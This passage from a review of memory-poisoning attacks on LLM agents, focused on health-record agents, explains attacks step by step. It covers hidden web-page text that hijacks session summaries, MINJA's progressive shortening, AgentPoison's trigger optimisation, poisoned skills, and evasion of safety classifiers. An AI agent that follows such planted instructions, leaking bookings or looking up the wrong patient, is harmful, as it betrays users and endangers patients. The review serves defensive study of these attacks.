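When a context fills up or a session ends, many systems condense the conversation and save the result, a process called compaction. The second prompt weakness is that summarising prompts seldom include an instruction to treat a web page differently from the user's own words. An outsider can also influence the timing of compaction, which is a further design weakness. A long enough page uses up the remaining context and triggers compaction while the page is still in the context. Salience-driven compaction poisoning combines this timing with repetition of the false claim, as in the penicillin example.

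Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on this channel using a travel assistant it built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book trips and read websites. The team kept Amazon's standard prompts, gave each user a separate memory and left Bedrock's optional protection against prompt attacks off.

The attack began when a user gave the assistant a link to the attacker's page. The assistant fetched the page and replied normally, because the text hidden in it was aimed at the language model that would later summarise the session. When the session ended, the system passed that model the whole conversation, including the text of the page. The hidden text imitated the markers that show where a conversation starts and stops, so part of it seemed to lie outside the conversation, among the model's own instructions. The standard prompt also included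 an instruction never to forget any detail. The model wrote the attacker's instructions into the summary as one of the session's goals.

Bedrock adds saved summaries, which developers can keep for up to 365 days, to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server. A clinic's appointment assistant with the same design could leak the reason for a visit, and the patient would see only a confirmed appointment.

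Keeping users' memories separate did not protect this user, because the attacker did not need access to the memory. Amazon's representatives told Unit 42 that such attacks are easy to prevent by turning on the available protections, and Unit 42 agrees that those protections stop this one. The demonstration shows that the attack can work in a minimally protected system, but we can't tell from one example how often it would succeed.

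### Solved tasks that become procedures

Hermes can turn a completed task into a skill, a set of steps that it saves and follows when a similar task comes up. Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it. To carry out skill-procedure insertion, an attacker needs a document that gets the agent to take one extra step during a task that otherwise goes well. The agent then saves the extra step as part of the skill.

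Skills also change with use, which can entrench the error. Hermes treats every step that ran without failing as correct and builds later versions of the skill around it. If an agent learned to fetch doses from an outside page while preparing one patient's medication list, it could use that page for every later list, and other steps might come to depend on it.

EHRAgent's saved cases carry a similar risk, because a program can look up the wrong patient but still run without errors and be saved to memory. Where all users share these cases, an attacker can corrupt the memory just by asking questions from an ordinary account, as in MINJA. In a hospital, the attacker could be a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. Dash and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker.

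### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a set of tests called MPBench to compare the six attack classes. It contains 3,240 attacks, with 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. The tasks involve files, web pages, e-mail, calendars, Slack messages, program code and skills. Another 2,997 harmless cases measure how often a detector raises a false alarm.

Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a task that exposes it to the planted text, and a language model then checks whether the memory contains the attacker's instruction. In the second, the user asks a related question, and the language model checks whether the instruction influenced the agent's answer or action. The study tested Hermes and another open-source agent, OpenClaw, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

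In the table, "effect" is the share of stored entries that influenced the second session, and "both" is storage multiplied by effect.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Effect | Both | Hermes: stored | Effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
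| False statement of fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned skill | Not applicable | | | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

False statements of fact had a later effect in about one in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than one in four on Hermes. Both used the same language model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and starts to condense its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memory into its instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent decides to search it.

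Dash and colleagues conclude that eager writing and retrieval help an agent with long tasks but also make it easier to poison. MPBench supports the claim about poisoning, but it did not measure how well either agent handled long tasks. Because the two agents differ in several ways, the comparison also cannot show how much eager writing and eager retrieval each contribute. The trade-off is still plausible for a health assistant. An assistant that loads every saved note will have the penicillin allergy in its context when needed, along with anything an attacker has planted. One that must decide to search its notes may miss both.

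The results might also differ with another language model. For e-mail, Slack and web pages, the benchmark put the planted text beside the user's request and told the agent that the text was untrusted. Real agents fetch such material themselves and may get no warning.

### Evidence from products in use

The best field data come from Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published in February 2026. Over 60 days, the company's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts designed to change what assistants remember. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026), the prompts were associated with 31 organisations in 14 industries. They were meant to promote a company, website or service by making assistants treat it as a trusted or preferred source.

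Many of the attempts used a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. The button was a link, and one click could open the visitor's assistant and submit a prefilled request that included an instruction about what to remember. Microsoft's researchers warned that such manipulation could distort advice in several areas, including health, but this warning does not establish that any of the 31 organisations was a health company. The researchers also counted attempts, and an attempt did not necessarily change an assistant's memory.

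MemoryTrap is an attack that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler explains that a single poisoned item could spread to other sessions, other users and the helper agents that the assistant starts for background work. Part of the problem is what he calls trust laundering, in which untrusted text mixes with trusted text and becomes very hard for people to trace. Habler says the method has been disclosed and fixed. The fix protects Claude Code users from that method, but other products with persistent memory need their own.

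David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in a November interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it is compatible with Microsoft's findings, because threat intelligence teams usually follow criminals rather than companies that want an assistant to recommend them. It also fits the MemoryTrap and Bedrock attacks, which researchers developed.

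Few attacks are known, but that is weak evidence that few have occurred. The Bedrock assistant behaved normally both when it read the page and when it later made the booking. A patient whose assistant recommended a pharmacy that an attacker had planted in its memory would have little reason to report it. Without a record of where the memory came from, an investigator might be unable to connect the advice with a page the patient opened months earlier.

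## How a stored error reaches later decisions

A false entry in memory changes a decision only if it is still there when a question arrives, the system retrieves it, the model relies on it, and its content bears on the decision. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* describes GhostWriter, an attack that researchers at New Mexico State University built. The false content entered memory about 98% of the time but took effect later about 60% of the time.

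### From entry to action

A stored error can disappear before anyone asks a relevant question, because a patient corrects it or a new summary leaves it out. If it survives, its effect depends heavily on the memory system. Yang and colleagues measured this in MemoryDojo with an agent that ran on GPT-5.6-Luna and did banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In the first session, the attacker planted text in one tool result calling for an extra action, such as a $10 transfer to a certain account, and did nothing after that. The table covers 93 runs, each with tasks from a single field.

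| Memory system | Later tasks for which it retrieved the poison | Share of those in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Share of all later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

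The systems differ most in retrieval. Graphiti saves the full text of a session but returns short facts about how people and things relate. In one banking run, the saved text contained the planted instruction word for word, but the returned facts did not include it. When Memora finds a harmless fact, it may also load the whole session the fact came from, including anything an attacker planted there.

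Rewording the planted text made the agent more likely to carry out the planted action after retrieving it. When another language model rewrote the text over several rounds of trials, the share of retrievals that the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%, while Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%.

An agent is harder to mislead if it can look up the truth. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant credible false memories. The target agent often saw the false memory but still answered with the correct value, which it got from a tool. An EHR agent that checks the hospital's medication list could reject a false dose in the same way. It could not use this check to catch a false clinic rule if the real rule were missing from every database it consults.

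The entry must also be relevant to the question. In MemoryDojo runs that mixed the four fields, the agent carried out the planted action less often during tasks outside the poisoned entry's field. The system retrieved the entry less often for those tasks, but the larger difference was that the agent acted on it less often once it was retrieved.

### Estimating the number of affected decisions

A simple formula combines these conditions:

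affected decisions = q × d × r × f

Here q is the number of matching queries per day, meaning those whose answer the entry could change, and d is the number of days until someone discovers and removes the entry. r is the chance that the system retrieves the entry for a matching query, and f is the chance that the agent then follows it.

Suppose a clinic's agent has stored a false note that patients no longer need a kidney test before starting metformin. Staff ask 20 questions a day about starting metformin, and nobody discovers the note for 30 days. The system retrieves it for half the questions, and the agent follows it in 40% of those cases. The note affects 20 × 30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 120 decisions. These numbers are invented, and the next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

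| Change | Calculation | Affected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 30 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 120 |
| 5 matching questions a day | 5 × 30 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 30 |
| Discovery after 3 days | 20 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 12 |
| Discovery after 300 days | 20 × 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 1,200 |
| Retrieval for 90% of matching questions | 20 × 30 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 216 |
| Agent follows the note 10% of the time | 20 × 30 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 30 |

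Halving any factor halves the result, but some factors can grow more than others. Retrieval can't exceed 100%, so a memory system that retrieved the error every time would only double the 120 decisions to 240. The time until discovery has no upper limit. A clinic that can't make its agent less likely to rely on what it retrieves may still be able to find errors sooner.

If MemoryDojo's rates replaced the invented ones, the same 600 questions would lead to about 126 affected decisions in A-MEM and 47 in Graphiti. These rates come from office work, so they only suggest how much the choice of memory system could matter in a clinic.

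The formula counts decisions without weighting them by seriousness. A skipped kidney test matters far more for someone whose kidneys are failing than for most healthy 30-year-olds. The formula also leaves out the chance that a clinician notices the mistake before it reaches the patient. It does not fit an attack that splits false content over several entries, because no single entry's retrieval chance describes the whole attack.

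An average also may not show who bears the risk. In Letta, the planted text affected 15.3% of later tasks but only 16.7% of runs. Unless those runs were mainly the longest ones, the agent must have carried out the planted action in most of their tasks. In A-MEM, the effect was spread more thinly over nearly half of the runs. For the clinic, 120 affected decisions could mean one bad answer for each of 120 patients or 12 for each of 10.

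The biggest simplification is treating r and f as constant. They can fall as genuine entries accumulate and are retrieved instead of the error, or rise as the agent makes copies of the error.

### When the agent confirms its own error

Suppose the clinic's agent retrieves the false metformin note on Monday and tells a nurse that a new patient can start the drug without a kidney test. At the end of the session, it saves a summary that includes the words "no kidney test needed". On Thursday, a nurse asks about another patient, and the agent retrieves both the note and the summary. Because the two entries agree, they look like independent support, but the summary exists only because of the note. Each copy can also displace the genuine guideline from the limited number of entries the agent retrieves.

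Yang and colleagues measured how often later sessions retrieved such copies. They identified the original poisoned entries by comparing the memory before and after the first session. For each later session that retrieved poisoned entries, they checked whether those entries were the originals or ones the system had written or changed since. At least one written or changed entry appeared in 18% of these sessions in Graphiti and 40% in A-MEM, with the other systems in between. With the improved wording, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original entries would have left these copies in memory.

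Because this test kept retrieved text out of memory updates, the copies must have come from what the agent said and did. A system that saves its whole context would probably make more copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the improved text both produced more copies and was more persuasive in itself.

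An agent that saves general rules from past tasks can relearn a faulty rule after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. The agent acts on the faulty rule, saves a record of what it did, and later draws the same rule from that record. In their alternative, the agent saves only a record of each task and its outcome, and works out fresh guidance for each new task. This design had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested. It may be harder to use in a clinic, where the consequence of a skipped kidney test might not appear in the record for months.

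### How agents imitate past cases

Errors can spread through memory without an attacker. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that use their own past work as examples. One was EHRAgent, which answered 2,392 questions about hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. Another predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks on computer networks.

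In all three, the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but if it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may then save its new answer as another example.

EHRAgent started with 100 stored cases and retrieved four for each question. The researchers compared four rules for saving new ones.

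| What EHRAgent saved | Accuracy | Cases in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 100 |
| Every answer | 13.04% | 2,411 |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.35% | 1,881 |
| Answers that matched the known correct answer | 38.86% | 1,012 |

When the agent saved every case to memory, it answered only 13% of the questions correctly, which was worse than when it saved none. Most of the cases it added were therefore wrong. A filter that kept only correct answers roughly tripled its accuracy, although it saved fewer than half as many cases.

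Xiong and colleagues describe this strict filter as a stand-in for human review, but it compared each answer with an answer key, which a hospital doesn't have for its everyday questions. The experiment also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and even the best accuracy was below 40%. A stronger model would make fewer errors and so store fewer of them, which means the accuracy figures are not reliable estimates for a current product.

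The clearest evidence that errors compound comes from the driving agent. For each rule about what to save, the researchers ran a second version that retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's saved paths with correct ones. The agent using its own paths did worse from the start, and the gap widened when it saved everything or when a language model chose what to save. With the strict filter, it caught up after about 2,000 tasks. The published comparison doesn't give an equivalent figure for EHRAgent, so that agent's lower accuracy when it saved everything is less direct evidence of the same process.

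Errors in an agent's initial memory can also affect later decisions. Adding noise to the driving agent's initial examples made its performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent saved nothing new. A hospital that loads an agent with old cases could therefore introduce errors on the first day.

Routine clean-up may not remove these errors. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting cases that the agent had seldom retrieved. Combined with the strict filter, this cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 cases to 302 with almost no change in accuracy. But a false case that matches many questions would be retrieved often and so would stay. Deleting cases that had led to poor answers raised accuracy to 42.65%, but this again required knowing which answers were poor.

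An attacker can exploit the same imitation by planting false precedents, as Srivastava and He did in *MemoryGraft* (2025).

### Effects over many sessions

A long series of tasks gives a false entry more chances to cause harm, even if its influence on each task weakens. Yang and colleagues ran some agents for up to 60 sessions. As more sessions passed after the text was planted, the share of tasks affected fell in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15%, even after more than 30 sessions. Letta includes a small block of core memory in every context, so an entry in that block doesn't have to be retrieved by a similarity search each time.

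In another set of runs, the researchers first loaded each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, which offered some protection. Letta then retrieved the poison for only 8% of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it. Memora still retrieved it for 44%. With Memora, the agent took the planted action in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. A patient who consults an assistant every week could therefore be much more likely to receive bad advice at least once than the rate for a single question suggests.

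A new patient might be at greater risk from a false entry than one with years of notes, because the new patient's record has fewer true entries to offset it. MemoryDojo did not test health records, however. A long history would also help less if much of it concerned the same mistaken diagnosis.

Some attacks do nothing at first, such as the one Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning. Researchers at the University of Calgary studied such delays in 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a record of an agent working through several steps. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers explains in Homeland Security Newswire that some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Slow drift and triggered backdoors could pass evaluations that examined individual steps.

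An agent can pass testing before a hospital uses it and still contain a backdoor that is triggered later. To measure slow drift, a reviewer needs the original value, such as a patient's first blood-pressure target.

The Calgary account gives no success rates or typical delays, so it can't be used to set d in the formula. It does suggest that d could be long, since the earliest decisions after an attack may all be correct.

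### How an entry loses its source

An entry's source gets harder to trace each time the system rewrites the content. Suppose a patient uploads an anonymous leaflet that calls a blood-pressure drug unsafe. The agent summarises the conversation and saves "patient should avoid lisinopril". If the system labels this sentence as its own summary, a later agent cannot tell that the advice came from the leaflet. A shared store makes tracing harder still, because the agent that retrieves the sentence may not have taken part in the original conversation.

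A label can also disappear when a session ends. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested FIDES, a defence that labels outside content as untrusted. FIDES keeps its labels in temporary session data, but the content goes into permanent storage. The label was missing in the next session in 101 of 110 test cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

The study's main experiment tested false documents written to look like official policy. Three agents prepared a report together, using a shared store of 90 genuine documents. The researchers added a false policy to the store, meant to make the agents include an identifier they were supposed to leave out, such as a customer number or a patient's medical record number. They tried 70 such policies, 20 of them for health records. For 65 of the 70, the agents included the identifier more often than they did without the policy,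 and the two classifiers that the researchers treated as the main test flagged nothing.

In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent was trying to follow rules that someone had changed, and it cited the false policy as its authority in its written reasoning.

Ahad and colleagues then asked whether automated tools could trace 64 failures to the planted documents. They write in their abstract that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods they tried did so. Another attributed 32 failures to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. Ahad and colleagues argue that an organisation would respond to an ambiguous result by retraining the model, which would leave the false policy in place. That is a reasonable worry, but they did not test how organisations respond.

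The abstract also overstates the failure of the safety classifiers, which are programs that label text as safe or unsafe. It reports that four classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. In the detailed results, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian detected nothing at 508 checkpoints, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the outputs and 14% of the documents at upload. All four classifiers passed most of the documents because the documents contained no obvious attack, only a plausible rule.

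The study includes a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish a poisoned memory from bad training. The proof assumes that the planted policy can't be told apart from harmless filler in the session log. But the log contains the retrieved text, so an investigator who read it could find a policy requesting patient numbers. Rerunning the agents without that policy would also show whether it was the cause. The practical lesson is therefore narrower than the proof implies, namely that an investigator should examine what the agent read before retraining the model.

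Several features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to hospitals. The store was small, and the system retrieved three documents for each query, so a planted policy competed with few other documents. The researchers wrote many of the policies to match the questions that all three agents would ask. They also used small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and gave documents no source labels. The harm studied was a privacy breach, so the results don't show how often a false policy would change a dose.

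A literal search found the forbidden identifier in 19.5% of outputs, but the figure rose to 87.7% when a language model judged them. Ahad and colleagues explain that the outputs often conveyed the identifier's meaning without using its exact name. Much of the reported effect still depends on the judge being right, so the result is somewhat uncertain.

### Spread between agents

Ahad and colleagues also measured how far an error spreads when agents read the same store. After a single upload, about three-quarters of the 65 effective policies affected more than one agent (33.8% affected all three and 40.0% affected two). The remaining 26.2% affected one.

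If a hospital's intake, prescribing and discharge agents all read the same false note, a prescriber could take their agreement as confirmation. Agents that share a memory are a poor check on each other, even if they run on different models.

The agents in the experiment also saved their reports to the shared store between sessions. The researchers followed 14 of the strongest policies over 20 sessions with four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a violation had fallen to 19% of its starting level, and it was still at that level at session 20. MemoryDojo found that the effects faded in most systems, but its agents worked on more varied tasks, and these 14 policies were chosen for their strength.

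In three of the health-record tests, one model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers had removed the false policy they planted. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary in reports the agents had already saved. The same model sometimes included identifiers even when no false policy had been planted, so the saved reports may not fully explain the result.

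## Experiments on agents that query health records

Much of the experimental evidence on memory poisoning in health care comes from tests on EHRAgent, a system that turns a clinician's question into a program that queries a database. An attack is easy to recognise because a question about one patient should lead to that patient's data, and a researcher can check automatically which patient number the program looked up.

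### The test system

The experiments use MIMIC-III and eICU, two research databases of de-identified intensive care records, and the agents' answers did not affect any real patient's care. Patients appear only as numbers, such as 30789 in MIMIC-III or 022-6959 in eICU.

Before writing a program, EHRAgent's language model makes short notes on which tables are likely to hold the answer. EHRAgent saves these notes with the program, so the model sees both when a similar question comes up. If a program fails, the agent calls a language model to suggest the likely cause and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

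EHRAgent makes many mistakes even without an attack. With GPT-4, Shi and colleagues measured a success rate of 58.97% on MIMIC-III and 53.10% on eICU. The agent produced a program that ran for 85.86% and 91.72% of the questions, respectively, so for about 27 of every 100 MIMIC-III questions, the program ran but the answer was wrong. Shi and colleagues note that in a clinic it is generally better for an agent to admit failure than to give a wrong answer. Without memory, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell to 51.73%, so a hospital that switched memory off to avoid poisoning would get fewer correct answers.

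The original EHRAgent saves only successful cases. When Dong and colleagues attacked it, they let it save every case, arguing that its users cannot judge whether an answer is right. This is a fair assumption for a hospital, where nobody has a set of correct answers to check against. Saving only the programs that run without errors would not have stopped the attack, because a program can look up the wrong patient without causing an error.

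### From a false link to a wrong weight

Dong and colleagues print one of their attacks on EHRAgent in full. The attacker, who has an ordinary account, asks for the first weight recorded for patient 30789 in MIMIC-III and claims that this patient's data has moved to number 4269, which belongs to another patient. In its notes, EHRAgent describes 4269 as the patient "previously known as" 30789, and its program searches the admissions table for 4269. The agent saves the question, the notes and the program in the memory that all users share.

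The attacker then repeats the question several times, attaching less of the claim each time. The search keeps finding the previous version, and the model copies its reasoning. In the last round, the attacker sends only the plain question about the weight of patient 30789, and the agent still looks up 4269. Dong and colleagues call this progressive shortening. It leaves an entry that is easy to retrieve later and hard to spot in a list, because its question looks like any clinician's.

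Suppose a doctor now asks for the weight of patient 30789 in order to calculate a dose. The search returns the planted case because the questions match, and the agent imitates it, as agents tend to do with past cases. If patient 30789 weighs 60 kg and patient 4269 weighs 90 kg, a drug given at 1 mg per kilogram would come out at 90 mg instead of 60 mg. (These weights are invented.)

The doctor would see a plausible weight with no patient number beside it, because the last line of the stored program returns only the weight. The number 4269 appears in the agent's notes and in the program, so a doctor could find the error by opening them. But the notes also give a reason for the change of number, and a busy reader might take the change for a routine merger of two records.

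The stored program also has an error that nobody planted. It takes the lowest weight recorded for the hospital stay, although the question asked for the first. An agent that imitates this case could copy both errors, and someone who corrected only the patient number would leave the weight error in memory.

### AgentPoison

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented *AgentPoison*, which they describe as the first backdoor attack that poisons an agent's memory. They assume an attacker with considerable access, who can add entries directly to the memory, knows which embedding model the search uses, and can insert a trigger into a later question. Knowing the embedding model is the least strict requirement, because triggers designed for one model often worked on others.

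The trigger is a short string of words, and the attacker finds it by solving an optimisation problem:

minimise L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x)

subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

The trigger is x. L_uni falls as questions containing the trigger move away from the clusters of ordinary questions in the embedding space. L_cpt is the average distance of these questions from their own centre, so it falls as they move closer together. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between L_uni and L_cpt. L_tar is low when the model is likely to take the action the attacker wants, and L_coh is low when the text reads naturally. The two η (eta) values are upper limits on L_tar and L_coh. As a result, only questions that contain the trigger land next to the planted entries, as with MemPoison.

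Chen and colleagues tried to make EHRAgent issue a command that deletes patient data. They first enlarged its memory from four cases to about 700, because nearly every attack method they compared worked when the memory held only four. They then planted two entries, with a trigger of two short text units, and tested the agent on 100 questions. DPR and REALM in the table are embedding models.

| Model and search | Retrieval success | Deletion command issued | Accuracy without the trigger: clean memory / poisoned memory |
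|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DPR | 98.9% | 58.3% | 73.0% / 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5, REALM | 97.9% | 53.7% | 71.6% / 74.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, DPR | 100.0% | 65.6% | 37.7% / 41.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, REALM | 96.7% | 68.9% | 32.8% / 34.4% |

The paper's abstract makes the attack sound stronger than the results show. It reports an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate across the three agents in the study, but the attack achieved its final goal in only about 63% of cases. It also gives the poisoned share of memory as below 0.1%, although two entries in 700 is about 0.29%. The retrieval figures are also puzzling, because Chen and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved case is poisoned. Two planted entries can meet that condition only if the agent retrieves at most two cases, and EHRAgent normally retrieves four.

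Chen and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model reworded each question before the search. In the main text, they report results only for a driving agent and a question-answering agent, where the attack still succeeded in 50% and 62% of cases, and they conclude that the attack is resilient. The defence worked much better on the health agent, EHRAgent, where it cut attack success to 17.0%, according to the appendix. EHRAgent's accuracy on ordinary questions was 75.1%, slightly higher than without the defence. Its trigger had no medical meaning, so the rewording probably often dropped it.

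The attack would be awkward to carry out in a hospital, because someone who could write to the agent's memory would still have to get clinicians to include two odd trigger words in their questions. The lasting finding is that an agent can retrieve a couple of well-placed entries ahead of hundreds of genuine ones.

### What MINJA achieved with GPT-4

MINJA, the attack behind the wrong-patient example, works without direct access to the memory or a trigger, but it requires users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues tested it on nine pairs of patients in MIMIC-III and nine pairs of drugs in eICU. For each pair, EHRAgent started with four good cases. They mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones that did not mention the targeted patient or drug, then asked 30 new questions that did.

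| Database and attack | Injection success | Attack success: average | Attack success: range over nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, one patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3% to 76.7% |
| eICU, one drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7% to 96.7% |

In one eICU attack, questions about phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure, led the agent to look up metoprolol, which lowers it. A nurse who asked how many days had passed since a patient last received phenylephrine would get the figure for metoprolol. Results from the two databases can't be compared directly, because the researchers swapped drugs in eICU and patients in the other database.

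Accuracy on questions that did not mention the target changed by less than one percentage point on average. A hospital that tested the agent with a standard set of questions would probably not notice the poisoning unless the set included the affected patient or drug.

Progressive shortening, which gradually removes the claim from the question, matters less to attack success than the attack's design suggests. On three of the eICU pairs, leaving it out lowered injection success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

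Dong and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained the planted reasoning, whether or not the agent completed the task, so the 57% attack success rate doesn't measure how many answers contained another patient's data. Since EHRAgent often fails at ordinary questions, some of the misdirected programs presumably crashed or returned nothing. *MAFIA* (2026), a study of a related attack, repeats MINJA on MIMIC-III with gpt-5.4-mini and counts a success only if the final program uses the wrong patient's number and not the right one.

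That model dates from 2026, but most of the published results on EHRAgent come from much older models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and Dong and colleagues used GPT-4. The health-record tests by Ahad and colleagues used models released between 2023 and 2025. A current model might be more likely to reject a claim that a patient's data has moved, but it might also follow its examples more closely. When Dong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in a shopping agent, attack success rose from 77.4% to 98.9%. GPT-4's rates therefore can't serve as estimates for a product that a hospital might buy today.

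### Adding six honest entries

Dong and colleagues started with an almost empty memory, but an agent in daily use would have a fuller one. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how a fuller memory affects the attack. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of patient 027-22704's last stay in intensive care. They repeated the attack with 50 versions of the false claim that this patient's data had moved to another number.

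In the starting condition, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two questions containing the claim, and the agent retrieved up to three entries. The researchers then tested the attack with six honest entries already in memory, four of them general health questions and two of them other questions about the same patient. In further tests, they doubled the number of attack questions and raised the number of retrieved entries.

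| Honest entries | Planted entries | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection success | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 38% | 27.27% |

When the memory contains only the planted entries, every example the search returns points to the wrong patient. Even then, the model follows these examples only about 60% of the time.

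Six legitimate entries in memory change what the search returns. Sunil and colleagues ranked entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, as the original EHRAgent does. The planted question is the test question with a claim attached. In one of their printed examples, even the shortened claim puts the planted question about 100 characters away from the test question. The two legitimate questions about the same patient are 79 and 94 characters long, and the test question is shorter than both. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so both legitimate questions rank higher than the planted one. A question about alcohol withdrawal therefore ranks above an entry containing the clinician's exact question. Some of the other claims were shorter, which may explain why planted entries still got into the context about a quarter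 of the time.

Sending four attack questions instead of two made no real difference, because the extra entries had the same long claims attached and ranked just as low.

With six legitimate and four poisoned entries in memory, an agent that retrieves ten probably retrieves them all, so ranking no longer matters. The 100% injection success rate for GPT-4o-mini is consistent with this. Attack success rose to 38% but stayed below the original 62%, presumably because the context now included legitimate entries too. Legitimate entries therefore seem to help in two ways, by keeping poisoned entries out of the context and by reducing their influence once they are there. Dividing attack success by injection success gives a rough measure of the second effect. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini followed the poisoned entries in its context in 23% to 40% of cases when memory also held legitimate entries, compared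 with 62% when it held none.

The results for Llama need a different explanation. Its injection success stayed between 93% and 100% throughout. Sunil and colleagues interpret this as the agent accepting the poison into memory, but for GPT-4o-mini they use the same measure to show whether the poison was retrieved. Llama's memory also kept growing from one attack to the next. Because every attack ended with the same test question, the memory probably came to contain that exact question with a correct program. Exact matches have an edit distance of zero and would rank first in the next search. If so, Llama's 0% came from an agent that had already answered the same question correctly several times, and the two models can't be compared.

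### Weaknesses in the test

The name of the study's code repository suggests that it was a university course project. The experiment covers only one pair of patients and one question, and some of the percentages don't match the stated design. With 50 attempts, three successes would be 6% and four would be 8%, so a rate of 6.67% must come from a different number of attempts. This discrepancy is too small to account for the fall from 62%, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

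It is also unclear which database the attack ran on. The abstract names MIMIC-III, but the patient numbers have the format used in eICU. The legitimate entries contain programs that search MIMIC-III tables for an eICU-style number. One of these programs, which the paper lists among the successful cases, still has a placeholder where the code for the lactate test should be, so it could not have found the right value as printed. The legitimate entries may have protected the patient simply because they repeated the right patient number, despite their faulty programs.

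A more serious problem is that the attack stopped early. In the full version of MINJA, the attacker continues until the memory contains the plain question with the wrong program. Sunil and colleagues left part of the claim attached to every planted question and used the plain question only for the test. This put their planted entries at a disadvantage in the search. After a finished attack, the edit distance between the planted question and the same question from a clinician would be zero.

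### Would a large hospital memory protect itself?

Sunil and colleagues infer that real systems would be much harder to attack, since six honest entries already had such an effect and a health-care system would contain millions of records. This confuses records in a hospital's database, such as laboratory results, with entries in the agent's memory. The search that guides EHRAgent runs over past questions and their programs, so a newly introduced agent could have a small memory even if the hospital's database is huge.

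Even a large memory helps only if the harmless entries are close to the question. Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless questions in three of their patient pairs and three of their drug pairs.

| Harmless questions | Attack success, patient swap (MIMIC-III) | Attack success, drug swap (eICU) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% |

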